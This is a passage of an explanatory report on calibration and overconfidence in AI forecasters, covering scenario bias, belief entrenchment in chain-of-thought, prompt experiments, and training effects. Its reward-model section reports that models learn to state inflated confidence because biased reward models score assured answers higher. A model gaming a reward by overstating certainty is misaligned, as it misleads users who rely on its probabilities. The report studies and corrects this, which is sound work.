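Suppose a story has five steps, each 80% likely if the earlier ones happen. The story feels about 80% likely because every step is likely, but the chance that all five happen is only 33%. With steps of 90% the chance is 59%, and with steps of 70% it is 17%. The outcome might still come about in some other way. If it does so in 20% of the cases where the story fails, its total probability is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.2, or about 46%, so a forecaster who reports 80% is still far too confident.

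Tversky and Kahneman point out that this error depends on the kind of outcome. Scenarios lead people to overestimate the probability of an outcome that needs a chain of likely steps, such as a plan's success. People underestimate an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure, because no single way of failing makes a good story.

### Explaining an outcome makes it seem likelier

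Making up an explanation for an event can make people more confident that it will happen. In a 1977 experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, participants read case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later have, for example, committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical but still rated it as more likely than people who hadn't explained it did. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, list later experiments with the same result for elections, sporting events and people's own performance on word puzzles. In one, the extra confidence lasted at least a week.

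Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed this research and proposed a cause for the increase in confidence. To explain something, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence. This assumption changes what information they look for and how they interpret the evidence, in ways that put the alternatives at a disadvantage.

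Bayes' theorem shows what is missing from this procedure. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Someone who assumes a hypothesis $H$ and checks how well the evidence $E$ fits it has estimated only $P(E \mid H)$. Suppose a forecaster gives a government a 30% chance of falling, then learns of a quarrel in the cabinet. The quarrel fits a coming fall well, because a government about to fall would have one 80% of the time. But if a government that will survive would have one 70% of the time, the forecast should rise only to 33%.

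According to Tešić and Hahn, research has consistently found that being given an explanation for an event also raises people's confidence in that event. A user who reads an AI forecaster's explanation may therefore trust the forecast more than the forecaster's record justifies, even if the forecaster's probabilities are well calibrated.

### Considering the opposite

If the problem comes from treating one outcome as true, one remedy is to do the same for another outcome. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) proposed this as a general correction and tested it on how people judge new evidence about social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Hirt and Markman report that the technique has reduced the explanation effect in several experiments. It has also reduced ordinary overconfidence, which can be severe. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff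 (1980) cite studies in which answers that people called absolutely certain were wrong about 20% of the time.

In three experiments, Hirt and Markman asked people to explain either one or two outcomes of events with more than two possible results. Explaining any plausible second outcome corrected the bias, even if it wasn't the opposite of the first. People also began to consider outcomes that nobody had asked them to explain, so they weren't just compromising between their two explanations. The correction depended on how plausible they found the alternative, so a weak counterargument may not help.

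Participants in these experiments explained the alternatives first and then judged the event as a whole, whereas the experts in Tetlock's scenario exercises rated each story separately.

### Measuring entrenchment in a model's reasoning

Writing a chain of thought may also make a model more confident in its first opinion. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests for this without needing to know the right answer. A rational forecaster's probability should be a *martingale*, meaning that its expected future value equals its present value. If you expect an hour of thought to raise your forecast from 70% to 80% on average, you should say 80% now. Your forecast may still change during the hour, but you shouldn't be able to predict which way.

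He and colleagues calculate their score as follows:

1. A model reasons about a question step by step.
2. A second model, the judge, reads the steps and gives a probability for the starting point and after each step.
3. Subtracting the earlier probability from the later one gives the change, $\Delta b = b_{\text{posterior}} - b_{\text{prior}}$.
4. A regression over many questions fits the line $\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b_{\text{prior}} + \epsilon$.

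The slope $\beta_1$ is the Martingale Score. For a Bayesian it should be zero, because the starting belief doesn't predict how it will change. A positive slope means that high starting beliefs tend to rise compared with low ones, which He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment*.

Researchers tested six models on forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, on opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and on whether a conference would accept a paper. They ran each model with no special instructions, with a prompt to be critical of its prior opinion, and with a prompt to argue only for that opinion. With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 slopes were positive. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper acceptance and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions.

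These numbers are small, but they apply to each step of reasoning. Suppose a model starts at 20% on one question and 80% on another. With a slope of 0.037, the 60-point gap grows by about 2 points in the first step. After five steps it is 72 points, and the forecasts might be 14% and 86%.

The forecasting results also show what happens when a prompt demands a one-sided account:

| Model | No special prompt | "Be critical" prompt | One-sided prompt |
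|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 (n.s.) | 0.016 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.045 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.076 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.007 (n.s.) | 0.034 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.013 (n.s.) | 0.074 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.052 |
| **Average** | **0.031** | **0.018** | **0.062** |

(n.s. = not significantly different from zero)

The one-sided prompt doubled the average slope, although Gemini's slope fell. This is close to a direct test of pressure toward narrative coherence, since the model and the questions stayed the same. The overall forecasting average of 0.037 includes runs in which the researchers told the model to be biased. The prompts had no consistent effect on the other two kinds of question.

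He et al. also had two copies of a model argue opposite sides. On forecasting questions, none of the 18 slopes from these debates differed significantly from zero, as one would expect from "consider the opposite." But the debate estimates were noisy, and many of the slopes were still clearly positive on questions about paper acceptance.

### Whether entrenchment means overconfidence

A positive slope can also appear when a model's first forecasts are too cautious and it correctly makes them more extreme. Suppose a model first gives 60% to events that happen 75% of the time and 40% to events that happen 25% of the time. After reasoning, it moves to 75% and 25%. Its final forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the slope is 1.5, far higher than any in the table. The model did violate the martingale property, but the error was in its first forecasts.

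We can tell these cases apart on the forecasting questions because their outcomes are known. Setups with slopes further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. For step-by-step forecasting, a slope of zero went with a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a slope of 0.04 with a score above 0.25. This pattern counts against the innocent explanation, but it is a correlation across setups, some of which He and colleagues had designed to reason badly. The forecasters were also weak, about as accurate as always predicting 50%. On average, the reasoning still moved beliefs slightly toward the truth, except under the one-sided prompt.

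The judge, GPT-4o, is another source of doubt. He et al. asked it for its own probability, as an independent observer, so the score partly measures how persuasive GPT-4o finds the reasoning. The judge also received all the steps at once. If the later steps influenced its rating of the starting point, that rating would already lean toward the conclusion, and the slope would be positive even for a perfect Bayesian. Random errors in the first rating push the slope down, because a rating that is too high by chance makes the next change look like a fall. Two human raters agreed well with GPT-4o (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), but they rated only about 20 problems each and did the task the same way.

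The six tested models are also much less capable than those of late 2026. DeepSeek R1, the only one trained to reason through reinforcement learning, was the least entrenched, so the scores may overstate the problem in current reasoning models.

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) provides a check that doesn't depend on a judge. Four models answered 100 resolved questions using a plain prompt and 37 variations. The table gives the average distance of the written forecasts from 50% and the estimated change in Brier score, where a negative change is an improvement.

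| Prompt | Distance from 50% (points) | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 13.4 | – |
| Reason step by step | 17.2 | −0.011 |
| Propose, evaluate and select | 17.5 | **+0.033** |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 | **+0.030** |
| List pros and cons | 15.2 | −0.009 |
| Imagine why the forecast failed (premortem) | 15.4 | −0.008 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 13.7 | 0.000 |

Only the two changes in bold were statistically significant. Step-by-step reasoning pushed forecasts away from 50%, as the hypothesis predicts, but it did not reduce accuracy and may have improved it slightly. The propose-evaluate-select prompt moved forecasts away from 50% by almost the same amount and made them clearly worse.

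The prompts that resemble "consider the opposite", such as listing pros and cons, had no reliable benefit. The models' initial forecasts were on average only 13 percentage points from 50%, so there may have been little overconfidence to correct. The prompt with the largest estimated improvement (−0.014) asked for frequencies, an approach similar to Gigerenzer's, but the improvement was significant only in a simpler analysis.

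In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested a prompt written by experienced forecasters. It has the model restate the question as a fact about the future, think of two or three related statements, and give new odds assuming that each is true. Accuracy fell significantly, by 0.023. The average forecast was 50% with this prompt, compared with about 42% to 45% for individual models across all prompts. This rise fits Koehler's account, because the prompt makes the model treat possibilities as true. But any of the prompt's several parts could be responsible.

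### Confidence in an answer the model "gave"

Committing to an answer may raise a model's confidence even without an explanation. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed models a multiple-choice question with an answer already filled in, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. They then asked each model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

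Six open-weight models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The average difference was 18 percentage points when they stated their confidence as a percentage and 27 points when they chose from phrases such as "somewhat high". For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the differences were 11 and 22 points. Calibration was also worse for answers that appeared to be the model's own.

The researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own earlier answer, so at least three of the four were wrong. The model hadn't reasoned its way to any of them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats its past output as reliable, as if it would only have given an answer with high confidence. That assumption has some merit in normal use, because a model usually gives the answer it rates most probable. The same overconfidence also appeared on mathematics problems and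 open-ended questions without a list of options.

This effect comes from decisiveness more than from narrative coherence. None of the tests involved forecasting, but the risk is easy to see in prompts that require a "Yes" or "No" before a probability. A forecaster could avoid it by asking for the probability first. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest another fix, presenting the model's answer as if the user had proposed it. That narrowed the gap but didn't remove the overconfidence. The confidence levels for the four options still added up to between 135% and 243% on average, depending on the method.

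### When the news supplies the story

Tetlock's hedgehogs forecast worse in the fields they knew best. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models 150 questions from the first seven months of 2025, first without news and then with up to ten snippets published before each question opened. Comparing the two sets of forecasts can show whether extra information makes models forecast worse too.

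News raised the average share of correct verdicts across the four models from 47% to 59% in finance and from 52% to 59% in sports, but lowered it from 63% to 49% in entertainment and from 68% to 58% in technology. With 25 questions per subject, some of these changes are probably due to chance.

Without news, a model forecast with 85% confidence that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June, citing precedent and the obstacles to making policy. After reading headlines that such tariffs were "likely", it forecast with 65% confidence that they would, and it was wrong. Karkar and Chopra call this *rumour overweighting*. In a case of *recency bias*, a model dropped its correct forecast that the S&P 500 share index would stay below 6,050 after reading excited reports of record highs. In both cases the news offered a story about where events were heading, and the model gave too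 little weight to how often such developments stall.

But in the tariff case the model's confidence fell as it switched to the wrong side, and in the share-index case it ended at only 54%, so these errors don't look like ordinary overconfidence. A calibration measure averaged over all questions could miss such errors.

The study's probability scores can't settle the question. GPT-4.1 got 88% of its geopolitical verdicts right without news, but its Brier score on those questions was 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its verdicts, that score could have been at most 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1, or 0.34. Some of its confidence in "no" was probably scored as a probability of "yes". The verdicts are more reliable evidence, and they suggest that newer models may perform better with news. GPT-5, the newest of the four, was at least as accurate with news as without it on every subject, while the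 other three lost between 2 and 4 percentage points of accuracy overall.

### The case for stories

Some researchers defend the use of stories. *Conviction Narrative Theory* describes how people use them to make choices under radical uncertainty. For example, a government facing a new virus may have to decide whether the situation is more like flu or plague before it can imagine what any policy would do. Even Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warn against using them as the main way to estimate a probability.

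Some early evidence suggested that stories could improve a model's forecasts. In *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) asked versions of ChatGPT with training data ending in September 2021 about events in 2022. They either asked for a prediction directly or asked for a scene set in the future in which a character mentions what happened, and they repeated each prompt 100 times. With the story prompt, GPT-4 named the right winner for each of the four acting Oscars in 42% to 100% of its answers, far more often than with the direct prompt, but it failed on Best Picture.

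The result is weak evidence about calibration, because a hundred answers about Best Actor all concern one event. The comparison was also uneven, because ChatGPT refused to predict inflation and unemployment when asked directly but readily wrote a speech in which the head of the US Federal Reserve recited the figures. The story got the model to answer, but that doesn't show that it helped the model reason. When Pham and Cunningham told the model about Russia's invasion of Ukraine before asking for the speech, the figures became less accurate, although the information was true and relevant.

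Story prompts did worse in a later test with more questions. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave 12 models 334 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with the same news articles for both kinds of prompt. For the story prompt, Lu asked for a script, set on the day the question resolved, in which the famous forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the outcome. Lu specified that the two are never wrong, because otherwise the models sometimes wrote scenes in which the forecasters regretted a bad forecast.

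Eleven of the 12 models did worse with the script, and the other, a Qwen model, improved only slightly. The Brier score rose from 0.135 to 0.199 for OpenAI's o3 and from 0.180 to 0.269 for DeepSeek V3. On a separate set of 130 questions, 10 of the 12 models did worse.

With direct prompts, the models were typically overconfident about events they considered likely. The script demanded a definite story from infallible experts, yet it surprisingly made two versions of Claude extremely underconfident. They gave about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. One possible reason is that Lu combined five answers to each question. If each script led to a confident forecast but the forecasts pointed to different outcomes, their average would land near the middle.

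## What preference training does to a model's probabilities

Unlike a prompt, training affects every forecast a model makes. Base models are a useful starting point for measuring its effect because their probabilities are well calibrated on many questions with known answers. Many of them become overconfident after post-training.

### Why predicting text tends to produce calibration

During pre-training, developers use the log score to grade a model's prediction of each token. This score is strictly proper, but that doesn't guarantee calibration, because training might end before the model has learned good probabilities.

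Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that training would already have removed a systematic error in confidence, because removing one is easy. Suppose a model puts 70% on its favourite answer to each of several thousand questions, and those answers are right only 60% of the time. Lowering 70% to 60% on all of these questions, and raising the other answers in proportion, reduces the average penalty by

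$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023$$

The gain is small, but the model doesn't have to learn anything new about the questions to get it.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's confidence in its top answers is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce its penalty. They then assume that pre-training finds every such adjustment the model can easily learn. They can prove only weaker statements about this second step, so the whole explanation is a conjecture, which they test by experiment.

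A model may find it hard to learn to adjust how often it gives an answer, because it writes one token at a time. To answer "Paris" less often, it must also write "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" less often. It therefore has to change its probabilities from the first token on, even though "The" could begin a right answer or a wrong one. To do this, it has to estimate, before writing anything, how likely it is to end up answering "Paris", whether or not that is correct.

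Nakkiran and colleagues draw three predictions from this:

- Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly.
- Preference training and other reinforcement learning can break calibration, because they don't use the log penalty.
- A chain of thought can break calibration, because a model often can't foresee where its reasoning will end.

### Turning fifty answers into a confidence

Testing these predictions requires a measure of confidence that works for free-form answers. Nakkiran and colleagues obtain one in three steps:

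1. They give the model a question, preceded by five examples in the desired style, and collect 50 answers, drawn at random according to the model's own probabilities.
2. They group the answers by meaning. For most of the mathematics questions a simple program extracts the final result. For the rest, a second language model reduces each answer to a short standard form.
3. The share of answers in the largest group is the model's confidence. The model is right if that group matches the correct answer.

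If 35 of the 50 answers amount to "Paris", the model's confidence is 70%.

The researchers ran more than 650 of these tests on models from four families, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used two sets of math problems, GSM8K (school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. Each model answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or with a chain of thought.

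| Model and style of answer | Calibration |
|---|---|
| Base model, word or phrase | Reliably good |
| Base model, full sentence | Reliably good |
| Base model, chain of thought | Too cautious on mathematics |
| Post-trained model, word, phrase or sentence | Often poor, usually overconfident |
| Post-trained model, chain of thought | Too cautious on school mathematics, overconfident on competition mathematics |

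Size made little difference to the calibration of base models that answered directly. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were wrong more often, but they were still well calibrated because their answers were also more scattered. A weak model can be well calibrated without being very informative, like Forecaster A, who gave every question a 30% chance.

One comparison comes close to isolating the effect of preference training. It uses three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with both supervised fine-tuning and *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). Supervised fine-tuning uses the log penalty to train a model to imitate example answers. DPO is a form of preference training that works directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The DPO version was badly calibrated and the other two were better, as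 Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation implies, but the comparison covers only one small model and its fine-tuned versions.

### Why reasoning removes the guarantee

A model working through a hard mathematics problem usually can't tell what its answer will be until it has done the work, so it can't make the early adjustments that would keep its answers calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training a small add-on for each of several Qwen base models to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted well, the model also tended to be well calibrated.

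Losing the guarantee didn't make the base models overconfident. On school mathematics, a model's 50 chains of thought often reached several answers, but the most common one was almost always correct. If 30 of the 50 reach the right answer, the model's measured confidence is 60%, even though it gets nearly all questions of that kind right.

This result counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which written reasoning always makes a model overconfident, but it may not carry over to forecasting. Mistakes in arithmetic produce many different wrong numbers, so the right number can be the most common answer with only a modest share of the total. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so every mistaken chain of thought would lead to it. If the chains rely on the same persuasive but false story, a large majority of them could be wrong.

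### How far post-training moves the probabilities

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found that models are more confident in answers they appear to have given themselves, also compared base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models. They used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The table shows the average calibration error (ECE) in percentage points, measured both from the probabilities of the answer letters and from the percentages the models wrote when asked how confident they were.

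| Version of the model | Answer-letter probabilities | Written percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 6 | 39 |
| Post-trained, plain prompt | 19 | 55 |
| Post-trained, chat format | 22 | 61 |

Post-training made both measures worse. Accuracy rose by about 4 points, but the Brier score of the answer-letter probabilities worsened for all six models because the extra accuracy did not make up for the overconfidence. The models therefore did not become more like Forecaster B, who had imperfect calibration but a good overall score.

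Even the base models wrote poorly calibrated percentages, partly because the researchers again asked about each of the four options separately. Still, base models are evidently well calibrated in the probabilities they assign to answers, but not in the confidence they write down. Someone who replaced an AI forecaster with its base model and asked it for a percentage might gain very little.

"Post-training" in this comparison covers every step between the base model and the assistant. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) separates these steps for OLMo-2, whose developers released its full training pipeline. In the test, a model must produce answers in set proportions, and the score is the share of probability that would have to move to match the target. If the target is 50–50 and a model's answers split 90–10, the score is 0.4.

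| Stage of OLMo-2's training | Distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After preference training (DPO) | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.442 |

Preference training accounts for 0.09 of the total increase of about 0.21, and supervised fine-tuning does almost as much damage. A Mistral model whose developers describe it as having had no RLHF also did worse than its base version. A Qwen model trained on trillions more tokens of ordinary training text, mostly code, did about as well as the original. Preference training is therefore only one cause of the narrowing in a model's answers. The base models weren't reliable at this task either. The task also differs from testing whether a model is right as often as its answers agree, which may be why supervised fine-tuning looked harmless in the Mistral comparison.

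Most of this evidence comes from small open models, because developers of the leading models publish little about calibration. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, still a standard citation, documented how RLHF affected that model's calibration. But in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the public reports for nine newer model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found calibration results in none.

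### Reward models that favour high confidence

In RLHF, developers train a *reward model* to give the preferred answer in a pair the higher score. The language model then learns to write answers that score well. If the reward model scores confident answers too highly, the language model will learn to sound confident.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models for this bias. They took pairs of better and worse answers from a standard benchmark and added a line to each answer stating a random confidence on a scale of 0 to 10, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of an answer differed only in this number, the reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even if the answer was the worse one in its original pair. The reward models also picked the worse answer much more often than before when it had the high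 number and the better answer had the low one.

On a set of common-sense questions, two models gave a broad range of confidence scores after supervised fine-tuning, but mostly high scores after preference training.

The researchers' attempt to fix the overconfidence is better evidence about its cause than a before-and-after comparison, which can't show that the reward model was responsible. They retrained the reward model to score high confidence above low confidence on better answers, and low above high on worse ones. Language models trained with the corrected reward model were better calibrated than those trained with the ordinary one, including a control group trained on the same requests for a confidence score. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, calibration error fell by 6.4 points and accuracy rose by 2.7. The bias in the reward model therefore seems to cause at least part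 of the overconfidence.

Leng and colleagues also tried leaving the reward model alone and changing how they calculated the reward. They removed the stated confidence from the answer, scored what was left, and added a correction:

$$r = \hat{r} + w\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the answer's score, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of recent scores, $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w$ is a weight, set to 2. High confidence now raises the reward only if the answer is better than average. This also improved calibration, but the formula has the same flaw as the linear scoring rule, because a model that expects its answer to be slightly better than average does best by stating full confidence. Enough training on this reward could push stated confidence toward 0 or 1.

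Leng and colleagues tested reward models, not human raters, so these experiments don't show that people prefer confident answers. They note that the datasets used to train reward models generally contain no stated confidence scores. The reward models therefore can't have learned the bias from raters choosing a "9" over a "2". They may have generalised from a preference for assured wording, but that would need a separate test.

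### Preference collapse

Preference training could make a language model's answers less varied even if the reward model had no bias toward confidence. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B. A model that matched their preferences would give A 70% of the time, but preference training tends to push the share well above that. Researchers call this *preference collapse*.

The standard RLHF objective shows how this can happen. The language model maximises its reward minus a penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability the earlier model gave to answer $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, the best policy is

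$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

In the usual statistical model of preferences, a 70% preference for answer A over answer B means that A's reward is higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. If the earlier model gave the two answers equally often, the new model gives A 70% of the time with a weight of $\beta = 1$, and 99.98% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. The 99.98% result is sensible if the aim is to give each user the more popular answer, but it represents a 70% chance poorly.

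Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, propose that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model concentrates its probability on one option whether or not it is correct. In the four preference-trained models they studied, calibration error was between 14 and 20 points. They call the problem universal, but they chose these models for their poor calibration and left out the official version of Llama 3.1 8B because its calibration was decent. The figures show how bad the problem can get, but they are weak evidence of how common it is.

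The researchers then trained each model further on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with correct answers, using the log penalty. On new questions from the same sources, calibration error fell to between 2 and 7 points, and accuracy rose slightly. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the models' ordinary answers were about as good overall as before. This training reduces overconfidence whatever its cause, so the result isn't specific evidence for preference collapse, but it fits Nakkiran and colleagues' view that calibration depends on the scoring rule used in training.

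Training with the log penalty can also leave a model poorly calibrated if it continues too long on too few questions. A more intensive version of the repair, which also trained the models on the text of the questions, raised accuracy to about 90% but left calibration poor unless the researchers added a separate term for calibration error. Nakkiran and colleagues describe a similar problem in image classifiers, whose developers often continue training after the penalty on new images has started to rise. Developers of language models usually stop pre-training before that point.

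Preference collapse and biased reward models would affect different outputs. Collapse concentrates a model's answers, which shows up in its token probabilities and in repeated samples. A reward model that favours stated confidence raises the confidence the model writes down, which makes it the more direct threat to an AI forecaster that reports a written probability.

### What developers say they want

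Even if training pushes models toward decisiveness, OpenAI's published rules suggest that the company doesn't want its models to sound certain. In 2024, the first version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, listed "Express uncertainty" among the default behaviours. OpenAI intended the document to guide the researchers and trainers who work on RLHF, according to its *Introducing the Model Spec*. The February 2025 version still included the rule, which thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists as a guideline, the lowest level of authority in the Spec.

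In some of the Spec's examples, a single confident explanation counts as a bad reply. In one from the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), a user asks why they get dizzy when standing up. The reply "You have orthostatic hypotension" breaks the rules. An acceptable reply says that dizziness has many possible causes and that orthostatic hypotension is the typical one. When a user asks whether to buy a company's stock, the acceptable reply offers to set out the cases for and against. Both examples illustrate a rule about medical, legal and financial advice, so they may reflect caution about giving professional advice as much as any interest in calibration.

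OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced both unnecessary "caveats" and "overly declarative phrasing", and they credit user feedback for the changes. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec.

A deliberate policy of decisiveness is therefore an unlikely explanation for overconfidence, at least at OpenAI. The results on reward models suggest that overconfidence can arise as a side effect, even when the written rules are to express uncertainty. But following such rules wouldn't make a model calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model that hedges on every answer doesn't help users tell which answers to doubt.

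### From known answers to future events

Almost all of this evidence concerns questions that already have answers. A model may be uncertain about a historical date because it hasn't learned it, and a better model would answer correctly. Next month's inflation figure, however, is uncertain even to someone who has read everything available.

Nakkiran and colleagues' argument also applies only when the test questions resemble the text a model was trained on. They expect it to fail on questions about common misconceptions, for example, because much of that text is wrong. It may also fail on questions about events after the training data ends. A model trained on text from a decade of low inflation could be perfectly calibrated about that decade but far too sure that inflation will stay low. A base model's good record on trivia therefore doesn't guarantee that it will forecast well.

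How researchers measure confidence also matters. Nakkiran and colleagues don't study stated confidence, and a model whose repeated answers look overconfident could still write well-calibrated forecasts. The OLMo-2 results make this plausible because they come from a study of models that can describe a distribution correctly but can't produce answers that follow it.

Confidence measured from repeated answers also depends on how the researcher words the question. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that models can give very different distributions of answers to paraphrases of the same question. Sampling answers across several paraphrases made the measured uncertainty better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

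Leng and colleagues' results are the closest to forecasting, because they concern numbers that a model writes. But those numbers rate the model's confidence in an answer it has already given, whereas a forecast gives the probability of an event, such as a recession. Preference training might even teach a model to hedge its forecasts. A direct test would ask the base, fine-tuned and preference-trained versions of one model the same unresolved questions, and record both their written probabilities and their repeated yes-or-no answers.

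## Rewarding the right verdict and rewarding the right probability

When developers train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, they usually give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward doesn't depend on raters, who may prefer confident wording, but it still favours committing to one answer and gives the model no incentive to state an honest probability.

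### Why a reward for correct answers favours one verdict

Suppose a model faces many questions that look alike to it, and yes is the right answer to 70% of them. If the model says yes to a share $s$ of these questions, its expected reward is

$$0.7s + 0.3(1-s) = 0.3 + 0.4s$$

Saying yes 70% of the time would match the frequencies, but it earns only 0.58 on average, while always saying yes earns 0.70. Training therefore pushes the share of yes answers toward 100%, much as preference collapse does.

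Always saying yes is sensible if the user only wants a verdict. It becomes a problem when a researcher derives a forecast from the model's token probabilities or repeated answers, which now suggest near certainty. A probability written next to the verdict has a different problem, because the reward, like the zero-one score, doesn't depend on it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that such a reward penalizes a confident error no more than a cautious one.

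In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove that a model can maximise this reward by putting all its probability on one correct response. They present this as the only optimum, but on a mathematics problem a model could spread its probability over several correct responses and score just as well. The argument is stronger for a forecast, because if yes is 70% likely, always answering yes is the only policy that maximises the expected reward.

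They then trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems and rewarded it for correct answers. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. To measure overconfidence, they counted only the groups of answers in which confidence exceeded accuracy. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with confidence measured in two ways.

| | Before training | After training |
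|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence error, token probabilities | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| Overconfidence error, written percentages | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| Total calibration error, token probabilities | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Total calibration error, written percentages | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Accuracy when writing percentages | 46.4% | 57.4% |

The paper's conclusion that training worsened overconfidence is based on the first row. Some of these overconfidence figures are larger than the total calibration error, which is impossible under the paper's formula, so the researchers probably averaged over only the overconfident groups.

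If the model was overconfident throughout, the figures imply that its average written confidence rose from about 90% to 95%, less than the 11-point rise in its accuracy. But the written percentages became less informative. Before training, a right answer had a higher written confidence than a wrong one in about 61% of comparisons. After training, that fell to 53%, barely better than chance.

### Adding a proper score to the reward

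The obvious repair is to score the written confidence as well. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR). The model gives an answer and its confidence $q$ that the answer is right. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The second term is the Brier penalty. Damani and colleagues prove that this reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true chance of being right. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the best confidence to state is $q = p$, because the Brier score is proper. The expected reward is then

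$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

An answer that is 70% likely to be right earns 0.49 on average, and one that is 30% likely earns 0.09. The model therefore gains nothing by picking a worse answer or exaggerating its confidence in a good one.

The correctness term is necessary because the model chooses which answer to state its confidence in. With the Brier penalty alone, the 70% answer would earn −0.21 on average, while an absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn a perfect 0. Replacing the Brier penalty with the log penalty brings the problem back even with the correctness term, since the log penalty has no upper limit. An answer that is 60% likely to be right would then earn about −0.07 on average, which is still less than the absurd answer's 0. A forecaster who must give the probability of a named event can't switch to an absurd answer, so a proper score is enough on its own.

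Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They also tested it on six sets of questions unlike those in training.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
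|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The second row is consistent with a model that writes 100% after every answer. Its calibration error and Brier score would both equal its error rate, and here all three are 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on the other sets. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by less than one point. The effect was similar on mathematics, where calibration error was 0.10 instead of 0.26 and accuracy was 72.7% instead of 72.9%. But its calibration error on unfamiliar questions was still large, at 0.21, and forecasters often face such questions.

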